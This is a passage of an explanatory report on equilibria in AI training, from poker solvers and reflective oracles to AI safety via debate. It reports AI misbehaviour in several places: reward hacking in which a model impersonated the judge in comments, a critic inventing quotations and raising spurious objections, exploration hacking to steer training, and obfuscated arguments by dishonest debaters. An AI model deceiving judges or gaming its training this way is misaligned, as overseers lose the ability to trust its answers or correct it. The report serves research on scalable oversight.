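Poker programs exploit this with counterfactual regret minimisation. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by always taking it. At every decision point, the program totals the regret for each action and chooses actions with positive totals more often. Over many hands, the average regret per hand shrinks towards zero. Suppose it is at most ε for both players, and the first player has earned v per hand on average. Then the first player cannot earn more than v + ε per hand against the second player's average strategy,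 and the second player cannot hold the first player's average strategy below v − ε. The two average strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategy. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method to come so close to an equilibrium of two-player limit Texas hold'em that a person could not detect the difference in a lifetime of play.

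The argument fails with more players. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, learned six-player poker in a similar way and beat professionals over 10,000 hands, but its strategy was not guaranteed to be near an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not have protected it from losses against five opponents. Its record is evidence that self-play can produce a strong player without guaranteeing that its strategy is near an equilibrium.

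Averaging is also little help for GANs, because averaging the parameters of several networks does not average what they do.

Two other training methods aim for the equilibrium of a two-player game. One is adversarial robustness training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues described in 2017 as a saddle-point problem. An attacker looks for the most damaging small change to each input, while the model learns to withstand it. Attackers still have the advantage. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

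Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model towards the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to give the answer people prefer. This equilibrium is a sensible target even when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no single answer is best. In 2025 Runlong Zhou, Maryam Fazel and Simon Du adapted extragradient steps to this game and proved, in a simplified setting, that the current model converges to the equilibrium, not just the average of the models over the course of training.

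### Programs that predict each other

Players trained by gradients only react to one another, but even perfect reasoners who try to foresee each other's choices may not reach an equilibrium. Suppose two deterministic programs with unlimited computing power play matching pennies, and each has the other's source code. The first wins if the pennies match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first is going to show heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first predicts that and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would show heads. Assuming that it would show tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. If each program instead runs the other's code to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes.

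Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, resolved this with an idealised device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that output 0 or 1 and that may themselves consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a probability p, the oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

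A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered 0. If q is below one half, the oracle should always have answered 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case in which the oracle may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem, related to but more general than the one in Nash's proof, to show that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

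An agent with two actions can use the oracle to maximise its expected payoff. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let g be the expected payoff of action 1 minus that of action 0. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + g)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. The agent takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no. The program can contain a model of the other agents, who choose their actions by consulting the same oracle.

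In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. The first player's program outputs 1 with probability b, and the second's with probability 1 − a. If b were above one half, the oracle's answer for the first player would always be heads, so a would be 1. The second player's program would never output 1, so b would be 0, which contradicts the assumption that b is above one half. Ruling out the other cases in the same way leaves only a = b = 1/2, the equilibrium.

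Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in games generally, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions consistently. Every equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs also arises from some reflective oracle, so the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will play. In the stag hunt from the start of this report, both hunters go for the stag under one oracle and both take the hare under another. Under a third, each hunter independently goes for the stag 75% of the time. All three oracles are consistent. The hunters coordinate only because they consult the same oracle, whose answers already determine the equilibrium.

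### Learning who the other players are

These agents already know the others' programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked what happens when players have to learn how the others play by repeating the same game. They proved that play comes close to an approximate equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a broad set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies doesn't meet this requirement, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is not computable.

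In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct such a set, concentrating on players who do not know the rules of the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem and also proved convergence for unknown games. Purely Bayesian players may never explore an unknown game enough to find out what works, so the result for unknown games uses Thompson sampling. A player using this method repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

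Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, although it can never compute how close it is. They find the assumption that all the players share one oracle hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Two hunters who consulted different oracles could mispredict each other even if each oracle were perfectly consistent.

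### Cooperation between readable programs

Programs that can read each other's code can also reach outcomes that ordinary players cannot. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that sees the other's code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and its payoffs are unchanged.

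This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other player's code would make it defect. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile one. With a small probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one of them cooperates without running another simulation, and each earlier simulation then copies that move. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε. If ε is 5%, the defector gets 1.2 on average, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

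Both designs require that players cannot change their programs after others have read them. The bad outcome also remains possible, because two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

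## Is honesty the equilibrium of a debate between AI systems?

People can train an AI system on their own judgements only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. For questions too hard for that, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI systems:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
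4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's opinion, but the judge never has to hear everything about either place.

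The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. If so, Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, could find approximate equilibria and stay near them, and that debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

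### Why a weak judge can be enough

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, have to count the primes below 16. There are six, but Alice says seven. The rules require her to also say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count, so she splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second count again, so she claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is prime. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15, so Alice has to say which of them is prime. She chooses 15, and the judge only needs to check that 15 is 3 × 5.

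Four halvings settled this dispute, and thirty would be enough for the numbers up to about a billion. If Alice had given the true total and true figures throughout, Bob could not have won, so her best opening is the truth, even though the judge could never count the primes up to a billion.

The same method works for any long computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half has the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues prove a general version for a polynomial-time judge, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice has a winning strategy if she can make some first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second, and so on until the judge's check comes out in her favour. Every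 problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, can be written as the question of whether Alice has a winning strategy, so optimal play gives the right answer to all of them.

The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment with handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a network to recognise a digit from a few random pixels and used it as the judge. Two players saw the whole image. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The players chose their pixels by search, with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows that honesty had an advantage in this game but doesn't test whether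 players would discover that through training.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes he does, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that people debating physics questions could exploit this assumption with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

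Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. Both debaters know that one of the two claims is false, but the honest one would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the range again.

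The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof that the number is composite contains an error, without saying where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has a wrong step. If the judge checks a few steps at random, they will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

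When computation is limited, a lie can therefore be easy to tell but infeasible to refute, so honesty may not be the best strategy the debaters can carry out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw in it were it wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

### Changing the rules

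*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent then has to find a faulty step in a finished text. The honest side can win in polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

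Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, doesn't need the full text. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. Alice, the prover, breaks a question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was.

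Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably only 10 percentage points off, and after a second similar round he is only about 1 point off. So Alice gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

Bob could use the same method against a correct argument, by casting a little doubt on every step. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can overturn it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead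 support mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check.

Their guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, though she may still be wrong about any particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he has one that needs only moderately more computation than hers, but their construction uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice.

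*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that covers the same class of problems and gives Bob a simple procedure. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice lists 66 of them, two thirds, as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and catches a lie with a probability of at least 17/66, or just over 1/4, without knowing beforehand which papers Alice misreported.

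If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one false entry could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only 1 in 50. The rules therefore limit how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts, and Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument exceeds the limit.

A paper may itself be too complicated to judge, so Alice breaks the chosen subclaim down in the same way, and a person judges only the last one. With three levels, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, so 293 debates are enough for a 99% chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 subclaims.

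If Alice is honest and has a correct claim and a suitable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob can follow the procedure and will almost certainly win over enough repetitions, whatever she does. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. The guarantee holds for every individual question.

They also show that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ consultations to find a flaw. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 10%, they need at least 52 consultations.

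All these guarantees assume that humans correctly judge the subclaims they settle. They also cover only whether the answer is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater could establish a true claim while framing the evidence in a way that influences the judge's later decisions.

### Whether training gets there

A dominant strategy is a good target for training because a debater can learn it without predicting its opponent. But the debaters still have to learn what the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know this at first and see only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers.

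In one of their examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If the argument is the decisive one, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the responder says. If it is the weak one, the judge gives whichever answer the responder's reply favours. Neither debater knows which argument is decisive.

In the worst case for the responder, the proposer is right and uses the decisive argument every time, so no reply helps. A responder that tries to minimise only its worst-case losses therefore gains nothing by choosing one reply over another, and may always back the proposer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. Against such a responder, it then wins every round and never changes, so on average at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, however long training lasts.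 If the responder instead tries to minimise only the losses it could have avoided, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

That change of objective doesn't always help. In another example, debaters with the new objective still get half the answers wrong in the worst case, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake.

Errors by the judge can also cause disproportionately many mistakes by the debaters. For some problems on which debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k misjudged rounds can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer in all but k rounds, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to the rate of wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues built their examples to be difficult, so the examples show that convergence can't be assumed, but not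 that it usually fails.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a developer would have to show to justify deploying an AI research agent trained this way. The first main claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. The second is that the agent is mostly honest at such an equilibrium, which supports the case only if the first claim is true.

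Rewards that level off suggest only that neither debater can improve by a small change. A debater might also avoid trying a strategy, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and say that having no reliable way to rule it out is a major gap in their case. As one check, they suggest holding Alice fixed and continuing to train Bob. If her reward then falls significantly, she was probably not at an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar tested GANs in much the same way.

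### Does debate help the judge?

Most experiments have measured whether a judge reaches the right answer after reading a debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and co-authors had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Zachary Kenton and co-authors, also in 2024, found more mixed results when the debaters had no information that the judges lacked. Samuel Arnesen and co-authors found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. This is evidence that training makes debates more informative, but it doesn't show that debaters choose to be honest, because the models were assigned sides and half the time had to argue for the wrong answer.

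More recent results depend heavily on who judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate made people more accurate, but its effect on weaker models ranged from significant improvement to decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate without training the debaters for it, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

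### Does training make debaters honest?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. Alice's reward was the fraction r of the judge's eight votes that went to her, and Bob's was 1 − r. The training never used the correct answers, so Kenton and colleagues could use them to measure its effect.

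Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising because she had learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training with debate overrode the instruction, and she ended up nearly as accurate as before.

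Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might cycle. Once both became honest, they would no longer meet lies and would forget how to expose them, so one could start lying again and win for a while. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out a better strategy that neither player ever tried.

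Alice's answers became more accurate, but Bob did not become honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, yet late in training he rarely did, and often quibbled over the wording of the problem instead. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. The rules encourage this because Bob gains only when the judge votes against Alice, whereas in the 2018 game both debaters may defend the same answer. When Alice is right, agreeing with her gains Bob almost nothing, while a misleading objection may win him a few votes.

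Bob also learned to win nearly every debate by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited his critiques to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. In a similar experiment that year, Wells and co-authors found that the solver's accuracy improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics problems, where a judge can at least try to work out the answer independently. Neither tested debate on questions of value or open-ended research, where people would need it most.
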